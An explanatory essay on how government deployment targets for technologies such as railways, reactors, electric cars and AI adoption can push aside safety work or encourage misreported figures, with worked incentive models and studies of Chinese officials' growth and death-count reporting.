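# Government targets for deploying technology and their effects on safety

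## What a deployment target is and four questions to ask of it

A deployment target is a number of units, or a share of users or sales, that a government wants a technology to reach by a stated date. Governments have set such targets for high-speed railways, nuclear reactors and electric cars, and in the 2020s they began to set them for artificial intelligence. Renewable energy targets are unusually well documented. *Renewable Energy Target Setting* (2015), a guide from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), traces them to Brazil in 1975, when a presidential decree called for 3.5 billion litres of ethanol by 1980, up from 0.625 billion in 1974. Producers met the target in 1979. By mid-2015, 164 countries had a renewable energy target of some kind, compared with 43 ten years earlier.

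Critics say that deployment targets, which set a number and a date, push firms and officials to cut safety work or to report progress that has not happened. Some of the programmes they cite did go badly wrong, but it is harder to establish whether the target was to blame.

### Forecasts, subsidies, safety targets and bans

A target is what a government wants to happen, which can differ from what forecasters expect. The European Union wants 75% of its firms to use advanced digital technology by 2030. The World Economic Forum (2024) reported that, at the rates of the time, only 17% would be using AI by then. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) put that figure at 54.28%, while the target remained 75%.

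A subsidy is money that a government can offer without setting a target. IRENA complains that writers on energy policy fail to distinguish targets from the tools for reaching them. In Brazil, the target was 3.5 billion litres, and the cheap loans to distillers were a subsidy. The distinction matters for safety because a subsidy can cause harm on its own. If a government pays a fixed sum for every house insulated, installers earn more by working fast or billing for houses they never visited, whether or not a minister has promised a million houses.

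A safety target limits harm, such as deaths in mines, or requires a minimum amount of protective work, such as inspections. The same officials often have to meet both a safety target and a deployment target, and what they do then depends largely on which one it would hurt them more to miss.

A ban date is the day from which the old technology is forbidden. Britain has both a ban date and a deployment target for cars, and the two are easy to confuse. The deployment target is the zero-emission vehicle mandate, under which the share of each manufacturer's new car registrations that must be zero-emission rises from 22% in 2024 to 80% in 2030 (Department for Transport, *Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate Review*, 2026). Separately, the government has promised to end sales of new cars that run only on combustion engines by 2030, and of all new cars and vans with exhaust emissions by 2035. A manufacturer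 that misses its required share can pay for the shortfall, but it can't pay to go on selling banned cars. The 80% figure may still be lowered, since it was in force in November 2026 amid reports that ministers would ease it (Auto Express, *No decision yet on ZEV Mandate electric car sales targets relaxation*).

### The parts of a target

Any deployment target can be described by what it counts, when it is due, who is responsible for meeting it, and what happens if it is missed. China's 2004 railway plan called for 12,000 kilometres of dedicated passenger line by 2020, and the Ministry of Railways was responsible for meeting that target. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14301* (2025) counted reactors started. It made the Energy Secretary responsible for approving at least three, with the goal that each reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by July 4, 2026, and it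 set no penalty for missing the target. The European Union counts the share of firms that use cloud computing, big data or AI. EU institutions and member states have a joint duty to "cooperate" towards 75% by 2030, and a country that falls well behind faces at most a "structured dialogue".

The unit needs the closest reading, because small changes in it can greatly change how much progress is reported. By the European Commission's figures, 63.2% of EU firms used at least one of the three technologies in 2025, and on present trends that share will reach 75% in 2033. Almost 20% used AI, and the share using AI will reach 75% in 2035 at the earliest. Officials could cite the same report to say that Europe is close to 75% or far from it. China's State Council (2025) used a vaguer unit when it called for a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 for smart devices and AI agents. A penetration rate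 is the share of a defined group of people, firms or devices that uses a technology, but the sentence that sets the goal doesn't define the group.

### Binding and indicative targets

A target is binding if someone loses money, a licence or a promotion when it is missed, and indicative if it only states an aim. The distinction matters because people rarely take risks to meet a target when there is no penalty for missing it.

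A target's legal status is a poor guide to how tightly it binds. The EU's 2009 renewable energy targets were mandatory in law, but IRENA points out that the directive contained no specific penalty for countries that missed them. In China, only about a third of the main indicators in the national plan for 2026 to 2030 are mandatory, according to *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan* (Hofman, 2026). But the indicators also shape the performance reviews of central and local officials, and meeting them is "key for promotion", so even a non-mandatory target may bind a local official quite tightly.

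IRENA suggests more useful questions. Is there a fine, and who collects it? Can the regulator grant exceptions? Can the firm pass the cost on to its customers? In Texas, electricity companies that fell short of their renewable quota owed $50 for each missing megawatt-hour, and shareholders, not customers, had to bear the cost. British carmakers face a fine of £12,000 for every car over their allowance, according to the Autocar news story *Reports*.

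A heavier penalty does not always put more pressure on firms to meet a target. New Hampshire gave its regulator the power to take away a utility's licence for missing the state's renewable quota, but as of 2015 the regulator had never used it. IRENA warns that officials may find a very severe penalty impossible to apply, and firms can work that out too. If the penalty is light, firms can simply pay it instead of meeting the target. British electricity suppliers met only 60 to 70% of their renewables obligation on average, because they could pay a modest fee in place of the rest. That makes the target less effective at getting wind farms built, but it may be better for safety, since a firm that can pay for missing a target has less reason to skip a test.

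### Two claims, and why an accident proves neither

Critics claim that deployment targets cause safety shortcuts and misreported progress. A safety shortcut is a safety step that someone skipped, shortened or weakened to save time or money. Progress is misreported when a reported figure is false or counts things the target was not meant to count. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a programme may wire houses badly but report the correct total, or it may report houses that nobody wired.

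A figure can make deployment look better than it was without being misreported. In 2024 zero-emission models made up 19.8% of British car sales under the mandate, below the required 22%, yet the market complied with an "equivalent" 24.5%. Manufacturers had closed the gap with flexibilities the rules allowed, mostly credits for lower emissions from their other cars. The Department for Transport publishes both percentages. It would have misreported the result if it had published only the 24.5% and called it sales.

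Fast programmes usually come to public attention through accidents, but accidents are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that one home installation in 10,000 causes a fire each year, however carefully the installer works. A country with 20,000 installations should expect two fires a year. If it expands to 200,000, it should expect twenty, even though installers are as careful as before. The useful figure is therefore accidents per unit in use (or per kilometre travelled, or per year of operation).

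Even the accident rate per unit can rise without anyone taking shortcuts, because new designs have faults that appear only in use and new crews make mistakes that experienced ones avoid. The available evidence is also skewed towards failures. Governments order inquiries after disasters, so fast build-outs that failed tend to be much better documented than those that met their targets and hurt nobody.

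Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A large, hurried build-out will probably produce some accidents even without safety shortcuts, so one accident is weak evidence that shortcuts were taken. A dated memo cancelling a brake test so that a rail line can open on a national holiday is strong evidence, because it would be very unlikely to exist if no shortcuts were taken.

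Likewise, a clean safety record does not show that a country took no shortcuts. Suppose a skipped test would have caught a dangerous fault in one unit out of 1,000. A country could then put 50 untested units into service and have about a 95% chance that none of them was faulty. Accidents are seldom evidence of whether progress was misreported, unless they bring in investigators who do their own count.

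Four questions get closer to an answer, and they apply to a railway as well as to an AI programme.

### What was counted, by when, and who paid for a miss?

The law, decree or plan that sets a target usually specifies its unit and date. The penalty for missing the target is harder to find, because what matters is the penalty people expected at the time, and that may appear only in promotion rules or contracts.

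The case against a target is stronger if someone close to the work, such as a site manager, plant director or county official, stood to lose by missing it. It is stronger still if the body responsible for meeting the target also decided when the technology was safe to use. It is weaker if nobody stood to lose anything or if the target was easy to meet. A forecast made at the time helps show how demanding the target was. If the forecast was already above the target, the target can hardly have hurried anyone. If it was far below, as with AI in European firms, somebody will have to speed up or explain a failure, provided they stand to lose something by failing.

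### Which safety step or reported figure changed, and when?

Showing that a target caused rushing requires identifying the specific step that was cut or skipped, such as a trial period cut from six months to three, an inspection that stopped, or a training requirement that someone waived. It also requires a date, because the target cannot have caused a step to disappear before the target was announced, unless officials knew it was coming. This sometimes happens, and their papers may show it. Showing that progress was misreported requires a gap between the official number and a count by someone with no stake in it, such as a gap between the number of cars reported as sold and the number registered to an owner.

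Evidence that the dropped step did not protect anyone counts against calling its removal a safety shortcut. Engineers have good reasons to drop redundant tests, and a shorter procedure can be as safe as a long one. Michigan Public's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) reported that the American reactor programme sought speed in part by "radically cutting back" the regulations for test reactors. This establishes that the rules changed, but whether the change was a safety shortcut depends on what the lost rules used to prevent.

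### Do records tie that change to the target, or to corruption, competition or inexperience?

A target gives people a motive to neglect safety. Economists explain this through the multitasking problem, in which people put less effort into one task when another is measured and rewarded. The motive alone doesn't show that anyone acted on it, so the best evidence is writing from before anything went wrong, such as minutes that give the deadline as the reason for dropping a test, or a letter from an engineer protesting that the date is too early. Later testimony is weaker evidence because a contractor on trial and the minister who set the deadline each gain by blaming the other.

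If nobody recorded why shortcuts were taken, their pattern can help identify the cause. Shortcuts caused by a target should be worst at the sites furthest behind and in the last weeks before the deadline, and should ease afterwards. Other causes produce different patterns. An official who takes bribes from a supplier will buy bad parts for unhurried projects too. Firms racing a rival cut tests even in countries that have no target. Inexperienced crews make mistakes on slow jobs as well as fast ones, and make fewer over time.

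These causes also combine, and inexperience is hard to classify. If an industry had to triple its workforce in half a year to meet the government's date, the target did its harm through untrained workers. If the industry was already growing that fast, their inexperience is a rival explanation. Hiring records from before and after the announcement can often distinguish the two cases. If full records explain the change without mentioning the date, that is evidence against the claim. If the records are sparse, the lack of any mention is very weak evidence, because people seldom write down that they are skipping a test.

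### What would have happened without the target?

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the target. Nobody can observe it, so investigators look for the nearest substitute, which may be the same country before the target, a neighbour that adopted the technology without one, or firms too small for the rule to cover. The target looks responsible if these comparison cases kept the safety step and had fewer accidents per unit, but not if they dropped the same step at about the same time.

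Texas set a target of 10 gigawatts of renewable capacity, backed it with the $50 penalty, and by late 2014 had more than 12.9 gigawatts of wind power alone. IRENA thinks the growth arguably owed more to the unexpectedly good economics of wind than to any threat of a fine. If the turbines would have gone up anyway, the target deserves little credit for them and little blame for how they were built. Forecasts can be used to estimate what would have happened without a target, though not very reliably, as the jump from 17% to 54.28% in two years suggests. They also tend to include the effects of existing policies, including the target itself.

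Having no target also carries dangers. The Department for Transport says exhaust fumes cause thousands of premature deaths a year in Britain, so a slower change to electric cars would also harm people, and a fair comparison counts them alongside anyone hurt by a hurried change. An official about to set a target may do better to compare it with a different target than with none. The official could often keep the same number but set the date two years later, or add a safety test that someone outside the programme has to sign. A target can be better than no target and still be worse than one of these alternatives.

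## How a target can push safety work aside

Safety work takes time and rarely counts toward a deployment target. In a hypothetical case, a crew has 100 hours before a deadline. It needs 2 hours to install a car charger and another half hour to check that the charger is safe. The crew can finish 40 chargers if it checks them all, or 50 if it skips the checks.

Now a ministry asks for 45. With all checks these would take 112.5 hours, so the crew is 12.5 hours short, and each skipped check frees half an hour. If n is the number of checks it skips, then

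2.5(45 − n) + 2n = 100

which gives n = 25. The target is only an eighth above what the crew could do safely, yet more than half the units go into use unchecked. Each unit beyond 40 takes 2.5 hours, which is the time saved by skipping five checks. A target of 50 therefore requires the crew to skip all 50, and beyond 50 no amount of skipping is enough.

### Why the crew skips although society loses

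Suppose the crew gets a bonus of 1,000 for reaching 45 units and nothing for 44. Each skipped check costs the crew 20, counting the risk of getting caught and a bad conscience. It costs society as a whole 100 on average, mostly in injuries and repairs that fall on other people. If the crew skips 25 checks to reach 45 units, it loses 500 and gains the 1,000 bonus, so it comes out 500 ahead, while the total harm is 2,500.

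The bonus only moves money from taxpayers to the crew, so it makes society neither richer nor poorer. Society gets five more units, but each would have to be worth more than 500 to outweigh the harm. If they are worth 200 each, society loses 1,500.

The crew will skip the 25 checks as long as each skipped check costs it less than 40. With a target of 50, the same bonus has to cover twice as many skipped checks, so the limit falls to 20, at which the crew only breaks even. At 55, it can't earn the bonus even by skipping every check, so unless it is willing to lie, it may as well install 40 units and check them all. A higher target is therefore not always more dangerous, and the targets to worry about are those a crew can reach, but only by skipping safety work.

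The private cost of 20 will also differ between crews. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, distinguishes "honest triers", who don't fiddle their figures, from "reactive gamers", who share the aims of the people in charge but will game a target if they have reason and opportunity. Gaming means raising the measured number without delivering what it is meant to represent. An honest trier might put the private cost of skipping a check far above 40. But Bevan and Hood warn that people can become less honest under a target as they learn what they lose by not gaming.

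### The multitasking problem

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the general form of this problem, in which an employer wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one of them. In its opening example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the test covers.

For a deployment programme, let i be the effort a worker puts into installation and s the effort put into safety. The employer pays a fixed wage b, plus a for each unit of measured installation work. The worker's payoff is

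b + a·i − C(i + s) − ½ra²σ²

This is expected pay, minus C, the worker's personal cost of effort, minus a deduction for risk. The deduction increases with the worker's dislike of risk (r) and with how much luck and measurement error affect the measured result (σ²).

An extra hour is equally burdensome to the worker in either task, because C depends only on total hours. An hour of installation earns a, while an hour of safety work earns nothing. So whenever a is above zero, the worker gains by moving hours from safety to installation until s reaches zero. The worker will divide time between the two tasks only if an extra hour pays the same in both. The employer can't reward safety work because it can't measure it, so this requires a to be zero.

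Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a fixed wage will willingly do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the employer asks. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of the type they study has no performance pay, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the owner. Commercial contracts often do include such rewards, because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better.

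Safety effort falls to zero only because an hour of one task is a perfect substitute for an hour of the other. If more installation just makes safety work harder to fit in, a reward for installation reduces safety effort but may not eliminate it. The employer should then base the reward on the value of extra installation minus the value of the safety work it displaces. If more of one task makes the other easier, a reward for the measured task increases both.

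Suppose a crew can check a unit in half an hour, and an unchecked unit has a one in four chance of a fault that takes two hours to fix before the unit can count toward the target. Skipping the check then saves no time on average. But if the fault instead causes a fire three years later, it takes none of the crew's time before the deadline, so skipping the check saves them half an hour.

Workers in at least some factories behave much as the model predicts. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) offered 126 workers in five Chinese factories an output bonus worth about 40% of base pay, and hired inspectors to check quality in secret. Output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Most of this came from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29.0% and defect rate by 97.0%. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically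 significant increase in defects. The published version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports the same contrast.

Earlier tests had found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because managers in most of those studies could see the quality of the work. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, found no trade-off, which suggests that inspection may prevent it. The size of the effect may not carry over to dangerous technology, since the workers were making clocks, alarms and GPS devices, and people may take more care when a defect could kill someone.

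### Faking units, and the five responses to a target

The crew could also install 40 units, check them all, and report 45. Let f be the burden on the crew, from guilt and the risk of discovery, of inventing one unit. Inventing five units carries a burden of 5f, and skipping 25 checks carries a burden of 500, so the crew prefers faking if f is below 100. That threshold is five times the burden of a skipped check, because each invented unit saves the crew from skipping five checks. If inspections deter the crew from skipping checks, it still prefers faking to losing the bonus as long as f is below 200. A ministry that inspects the units it is shown, but doesn't count them, may therefore reduce the number of dangerous units while increasing the number of invented ones.

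Reporting chargers that don't exist does less direct harm than skipping safety work, since all 40 real units are safe. But officials will make plans that rely on the five fake ones, and drivers may go looking for them.

People can respond to a target in five ways. In the 45-unit example, they can add resources by increasing the 100 hours, miss the target by completing fewer than 45 units, skip safety work by omitting checks, change the rule or definition so that a unit takes less than 2.5 hours, or misreport by leaving the work as it was and reporting 45 anyway.

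| Response | What happens in the example | Cost to the crew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add resources | The crew gets 12.5 more hours | The price of the hours, if it pays for them | 45 checked units |
| Miss the target | The crew reports 40 | The bonus of 1,000 | 40 checked units |
| Skip safety work | The crew skips 25 checks | 500 | 20 checked units, 25 unchecked |
| Change the rule | The regulator cuts the check from 30 minutes to 13 | Lobbying, if any | 45 units with a shorter check |
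| Misreport | The crew invents 5 units | 5f | 40 checked units, 5 imaginary |

Working faster belongs in the same category as adding resources, because more gets done in each hour. The rule change is the hardest to judge, because a 13-minute check may be as good as a 30-minute one or nearly useless. A ministry could also redefine a unit so that chargers count once they are delivered to the site, even if nobody has connected them.

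Four of the five responses produce the same report of 45. Bevan and Hood point out that people who run a system by targets can't tell from good figures alone what has happened. All may be well, or the effort to meet the target may have made something unmeasured worse. People may also have met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or manipulated the data to hide a failure.

### Goodhart's law

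Before the ministry set its target, the crew checked every unit it finished, so the number of finished units was a perfect guide to the number checked. If the crew responds to the target by skipping checks, finished units rise from 40 to 45 while checked units fall from 40 to 20. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a pattern in past data tends to break down once officials use it to control people's behaviour.

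The regularity may not have been a coincidence. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding ring sales, which might well predict births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four main types, and the crew's behaviour fits the one they call a cobra effect. People who have an incentive to raise a measure do so by changing something that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant, which here is the half-hour check. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

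A target can also push safety work aside when nobody is responding to an incentive, because choosing whoever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. If some crews are fast because they are habitually careless, a ministry that gives its next contract to the fastest crew will tend to pick a careless one.

How much damage this does depends partly on how far the measure can drift from the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows mathematically that if very large gaps between the two are common enough, pushing the measure higher can drive the expected value of the goal towards zero. If large gaps are rare, pushing the measure higher can remain useful. By skipping checks, the crew can raise its count from 40 to at most 50, but there is no limit to how far it can raise the count by faking. So if a crew with 100 hours reports 80 units,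 the ministry should suspect that the crew made up units or changed what counts as one before it suspects rushed work.

### Thresholds and ratchets

The crew's bonus jumps from nothing at 44 units to 1,000 at 45 and stays there, which creates what Bevan and Hood call threshold effects. A crew with enough hours to finish 60 checked units has no reason to go past 45. One with 75 hours can't reach 45 even by skipping every check, so it has no reason to skip any. The pressure to skip checks falls on crews just short of the target, and results cluster just past it. Researchers have looked for this clustering, called bunching, in Chinese death counts and English hospital records.

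Paying for each unit would remove the jump in payment at the target, but the crew could still have a reason to skip checks. To finish each unit above 40, the crew has to skip checks that are worth 100 to it, so it keeps all its checks if the ministry pays 90 per unit but skips them all and finishes 50 units if the ministry pays 110.

The ratchet effect is the tendency for a good result this year to raise next year's target. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980) as a trade-off between a reward now and a harder target later. Soviet managers knew the trade-off well. Bevan and Hood cite the advice that a wise director beats the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

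A crew that holds back wastes capacity, but it has spare hours for checks. Safety is in more danger when a crew has already cut corners, because the next target then builds on a result the crew could not have reached safely. Suppose the crew skips 25 checks to reach 45 units, and the ministry asks for 48 next year. The crew now has to skip 40 checks, which costs it 800, still less than the bonus. If it had faked five units to reach 45, it would now have to fake eight.

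Governments find it hard to avoid ratchet effects and threshold effects at the same time. Bevan and Hood point out that basing each target on past performance makes ratchet effects worse, while setting one target for everybody makes threshold effects worse.

China's economic growth targets show a ratchet on a large scale. Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) found in *Taming Cycles* that local governments raised their targets aggressively in booms but lowered them only cautiously in slowdowns. Targets also grew at each lower level of government, with provinces aiming higher than the national government and cities higher than their provinces. If deployment targets grew the same way, a ministry might ask for 42 units, its province for 45 and the county for 48. The crew would then have to skip 40 checks, although the ministry's own target would have required skipping only 10.

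Other evidence suggests that the ratchet is weaker in some settings. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rise after good results but rejected the idea that this undermines senior managers' incentives. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial ratchet effect in an experiment that nearly vanished once there was competition in the labour market. A county official or a state railway usually faces less competition than a carmaker, so the ratchet may matter more in state-run programmes.

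### When a target leaves safety alone, or helps it

Defenders of targets argue that many useful programmes stall because nobody has a pressing reason to start them, and that a public numerical target with a deadline brings in money and staff, including safety staff. Some evidence supports them. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in a London School of Economics account of Bevan's research, credits targets with a sharp and steady fall in English waiting times. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one employer's quota of AI queries brought in many first-time users, but also a good deal of padding.

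In the 100-hour example, the defenders are right if the crew has time to spare. If it had been using only 80 of its hours and finishing 32 units, a target of 40 would add eight units without any skipped checks. But spare capacity doesn't guarantee quality. In the Chinese factories, the flat-wage workers had the most room to speed up, and their quality fell the most. They were earning a bonus for every unit past a threshold, so they had a reason to keep speeding up, whereas a fixed target of 40 gives the crew no reason to go beyond 40.

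In the example, the target need not push aside safety work if it brings in enough labour. With 12.5 more hours, the crew can finish 45 units and check them all. If the crew has to pay for those hours itself, it will buy them only if they cost less than 40 each, since skipping the checks costs it 500 in total. Society would gain from paying up to 200 an hour to avoid harm of 2,500. At any price between 40 and 200, the crew will skip checks even though extra labour would be cheaper for society, so a government that wants 45 units should pay for the hours itself.

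Chinese local governments found more resources when they fell short of their growth targets. Chang and colleagues estimate that a province one percentage point below its target increased infrastructure investment by about 0.4% of GDP, and that overly optimistic targets added debt worth 14.0% of GDP between 2011 and 2019. Governments can therefore add resources instead of cutting corners, but this can be expensive, and a target doesn't ensure that any of the money goes to safety.

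A small penalty for missing the target also protects the checks, but it slows deployment. If the bonus is 400 instead of 1,000, skipping 25 checks costs the crew more than the bonus, so it installs 40 units and accepts missing the target. British electricity suppliers similarly paid a fee instead of meeting part of their renewables obligation.

The ministry could instead keep the full bonus and refuse to count unchecked units. A crew that skipped 25 checks would then get credit for only 20 units, so it would have no reason to skip any. It would have to find more hours, miss the target or lie. It could, for example, install 45 units, check 20 and forge records for the other 25, which would leave as many unchecked units in use as before. The rule therefore works only if somebody can tell real records from forged ones.

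In their theory of job design, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. Installers relieved of checking would need 90 hours for 45 units, leaving 10 to spare, and a separate checker would need 22.5 hours. The installers could keep their bonus, since they would have no checks to skip. The checker should get a fixed wage and answer to someone other than the installers' boss, because a checker who shared the bonus would have the same reason to skip checks as the original crew.

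## What statistics show about targets, deaths and false reports

It is hard to study how deployment targets affect real officials, because a country usually has only one high-speed rail or reactor programme, and no programme identical except for its target to compare it with. Economists have had more cases to compare in two other fields. Leaders of hundreds of Chinese cities competed for promotion on economic growth, and English hospitals faced a four-hour limit on how long emergency patients could wait. Neither is a deployment target, since neither counts units of a technology, but both show how people behave when their careers depend on a number.

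### City leaders before and after 58

Leaders of Chinese prefecture-level cities, the tier below provinces, can't be promoted after age 57. A leader who turns 58 keeps the same office and powers but has much less reason to impress superiors. Hu used this rule in *GDP or Life?* to study how ambition affects workplace safety. Deaths in workplace accidents fell by 19.3% after a city's leader reached 58.

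The fall came mainly from smaller accidents. Major accidents, which attract reporters and national investigators and can ruin a leader's career, barely changed. Hu attributes this to local governments selectively relaxing safety rules in less hazardous industries while their leaders could still be promoted. Hu also used machine learning to analyse the cities' annual government reports and found more attention to workplace safety in them once mayors had lost their promotion incentive. In terms of the multitasking problem, officials reduced their effort only on the part of safety that their superiors weren't watching.

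Hidden deaths can't easily explain this result. An ambitious leader has more reason to conceal a death than one with nothing to gain, so more honest reporting after 58 would have made deaths appear to rise. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Leaders still in post at 58 are those who weren't promoted, and they may have run their cities differently all along. Reported deaths were also falling nationwide. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) puts the official decline at nearly 8% a year from 2005 to 2012, enough for a 19% fall in under three years without any change in a leader's incentives. The finding therefore depends on how well the analysis removes the national trend. A general trend should have reduced major accidents too, which supports Hu's interpretation, but major accidents are so rare that a real change in them could be hard to detect.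 The study was still a working paper in January 2026, when Hu listed Hao Yang as its co-author.

Zeng and Zhou (2023), in *Mayors' Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China*, used the same age limit to study growth. With data on 892 mayors in 277 cities from 2003 to 2013, when growth counted heavily toward promotion, they compared mayors just below the limit with those just above it. Cities whose mayors were still eligible for promotion reported growth 3.4 percentage points higher, a big difference given that reported growth averaged 10.9%.

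Cities give off more light at night as their economies grow, and mayors can't alter the satellite images that record it. If the extra growth was real, it should have appeared in those images. The table shows the effect of having an eligible mayor in percentage points, with standard errors (a measure of how far chance may have moved each estimate) in brackets.

| Years and mayors compared | Reported GDP growth | Growth in night-time light |
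|---|---|---|
| 2003–2013, ages 55 to 60 | +3.4 (1.5) | +0.5 (0.7) |
| 2003–2013, ages 51 to 60 | +2.2 (1.2) | +0.1 (0.6) |
| 2003–2013, ages 55 to 60, each mayor compared with himself or herself | +3.3 (1.7) | +0.4 (0.7) |
| 2014–2018, ages 55 to 60 | −0.8 (1.8) | +1.0 (3.1) |

The effect on night-time light was close to zero before 2013, and Zeng and Zhou also found little effect on electricity use, new firms or productivity. They conclude that eligible mayors inflated reported growth by about 3 points. To check that the light data were sensitive enough, they looked at a tightening of sulphur pollution rules in 2005, which cut reported growth in the affected cities by about 1.5 points and also dimmed their lights relative to other cities. In the global recession that began in 2008, growth in night-time light slowed sharply, while the weighted average of the cities' own growth figures hardly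 changed.

The headline estimate is imprecise. It is based on 295 observations from 115 cities, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 points. The estimate shrinks when the comparison includes younger mayors. The effect on reported growth disappeared after 2013, by which time the central government had given growth less weight in promotions but kept the age limit. A mayor's chance of promotion still fell from 53% at age 57 to 11% at 58, which suggests that the effect came from what superiors rewarded rather than from age. However, the estimates for the two periods are slightly less than two standard errors apart, so chance could account for much of the change.

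Zeng and Zhou found that mayors who reported higher growth were more likely to be promoted, regardless of the growth satellites recorded, so false figures seem to have helped their careers. New mayors tended to report lower growth in their first year if their predecessors had been under strong pressure. They may have inherited an inflated base and wanted to bring it down while they could still blame someone else.

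If relaxing safety rules had made cities grow much more, the growth should have been visible in the night-time light data. Hu likewise rules out changes in the size of the economy as the reason deaths fell after 58. So some workers may have died for growth that existed largely in reported figures. But this inference combines two studies that measured different outcomes, and it would be stronger if someone had measured deaths and night-time light in the same cities and years.

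### Whether a higher target means more deaths

A minister choosing between targets of 8% and 10% needs to know whether the size of the target itself matters. The age limit doesn't show this, because it changes how much a leader wants to impress superiors without changing the target. In *The Impact of Local Economic Growth Target Setting*, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared targets with deaths in workplace accidents from 2001 to 2019, using annual government reports from 31 provinces and from 21 cities in Guangdong. They controlled for lasting differences between places and for changes that affected all places in a given year.

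Deaths rose with the target up to a point and then fell. For provinces, if T is the growth target in per cent, the estimated relationship is

ln(deaths) = 0.271T − 0.017T² + other terms

This curve peaks at T = 0.271 ÷ (2 × 0.017), or about 8%. The average provincial target was 9.4%, so the typical province was already past the peak, and raising a target from 10% to 11% was associated with about 8% fewer deaths. For the Guangdong cities, the coefficients are 0.071 and −0.002, so the curve peaks at roughly 18%, far above their average target of 11.1%. The same increase in a city's target was associated with about 3% more deaths.

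Wang and colleagues argue that a modest target tempts officials to relax safety rules, while a demanding one forces them to find better technology and management. This might explain a curve, but not why it turns at 8% for a province and 18% for a city. Alternatively, booming places may set high targets and also be able to afford safer equipment. Wang and colleagues tried to address such problems by using the previous year's target instead of the current one. This helps only if last year's target is unrelated to other influences on this year's deaths, and a boom can easily last long enough to affect both.

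False reporting also makes both of the study's measures less reliable. One is deaths per 100 million yuan of GDP, which falls if officials exaggerate GDP, even if nobody is any safer. The other is the number of deaths, which doesn't depend on GDP and gives a similar curve. But from 2004 officials were also under pressure to keep reported deaths down. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether raising a target kills people.

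Chang and colleagues found that officials who are behind on growth also borrow and build. After 2010, a city one percentage point below its growth target took on extra debt worth 0.76% of its GDP, and its land sales rose by about 0.07% of GDP. The researchers regard this as evidence that China's reported growth isn't merely a product of false statistics.

That seems at odds with Zeng and Zhou, who found no jump in government spending among mayors close to the age limit. This may be partly because much of the borrowing went through financing companies outside the regular budget. The studies also cover different years and different questions, since a city can miss its target under a mayor of any age.

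Even the construction that did take place added less to prosperity than the growth figures implied. From 2002 to 2008, according to Chang and colleagues, each extra percentage point of provincial growth was associated with an extra 1.8 points of revenue growth at listed companies based in the province and an extra 0.9 points of growth in retail sales. From 2011 to 2019, both links were almost gone. National growth came within half a point of its target every year from 2012 to 2019, so officials were meeting the target more reliably while growth was becoming a worse guide to how firms and households were doing.

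### How a pile-up exposes false figures

In February 2004, after a run of severe accidents, China's work safety regulator gave each province "death ceilings", annual limits on accidental deaths in coal mining, on the roads, in fires and in other categories. The national target for the first year was a 2.5% cut in deaths. Every quarter, the *People's Daily* published each province's running total beside its ceiling, and exceeding the ceiling could hurt officials' chances of promotion. Because these were safety targets, officials had no reason to skip safety work to meet them, but they did have a reason to underreport deaths.

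The ceilings appeared to succeed, with reported deaths falling by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. Fisman and Wang tested the figures by dividing each province's deaths for the year by its ceiling. A ratio of 0.99 means the province just met its target, and 1.01 means it just missed.

Officials can make roads and mines safer, but they can't control the number of accidents precisely. The average province reported about 2,960 deaths a year. If these deaths were independent events, chance alone would typically change the total by about 54, or nearly 2%, so a province aiming for 99% of its ceiling would often end up at 101%. Safety work should lower deaths relative to the ceiling in all provinces without leaving a gap just above it. If officials remove a few deaths from totals slightly above the ceiling, there will be unusually few provinces just above it and unusually many just below.

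Fisman and Wang looked for this bunching with economist Justin McCrary's test. It sorts the ratios into narrow bands, fits one line to the bands below 1 and another to those above, and compares the heights of the two lines at 1. If nobody has moved any results, the heights should be about the same. For overall deaths, with 248 annual results, the height dropped at the ceiling by more than four standard errors. Chance would produce a break that large less than once in a thousand times. All the other categories had a significant break too.

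When Fisman and Wang ran the test on deaths up to the end of September, they found no break in any category except coal mining. There is no reason for accurate data, however unusual, to change shape in the last quarter, but officials who are adjusting a total need to know how far it will exceed the target. The break was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to hide or reclassify.

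Deaths could be easy to reclassify. The newspaper *Southern Weekly* reported in 2007 that a crash victim's death counted as a road death only if it came within seven days, and as a natural death after that. Officials near their ceiling for deaths therefore had an incentive to keep badly injured people alive for at least a week. The regulator also had to issue a note in 2007 explaining, among other things, that deaths at unlicensed firms counted as workplace deaths.

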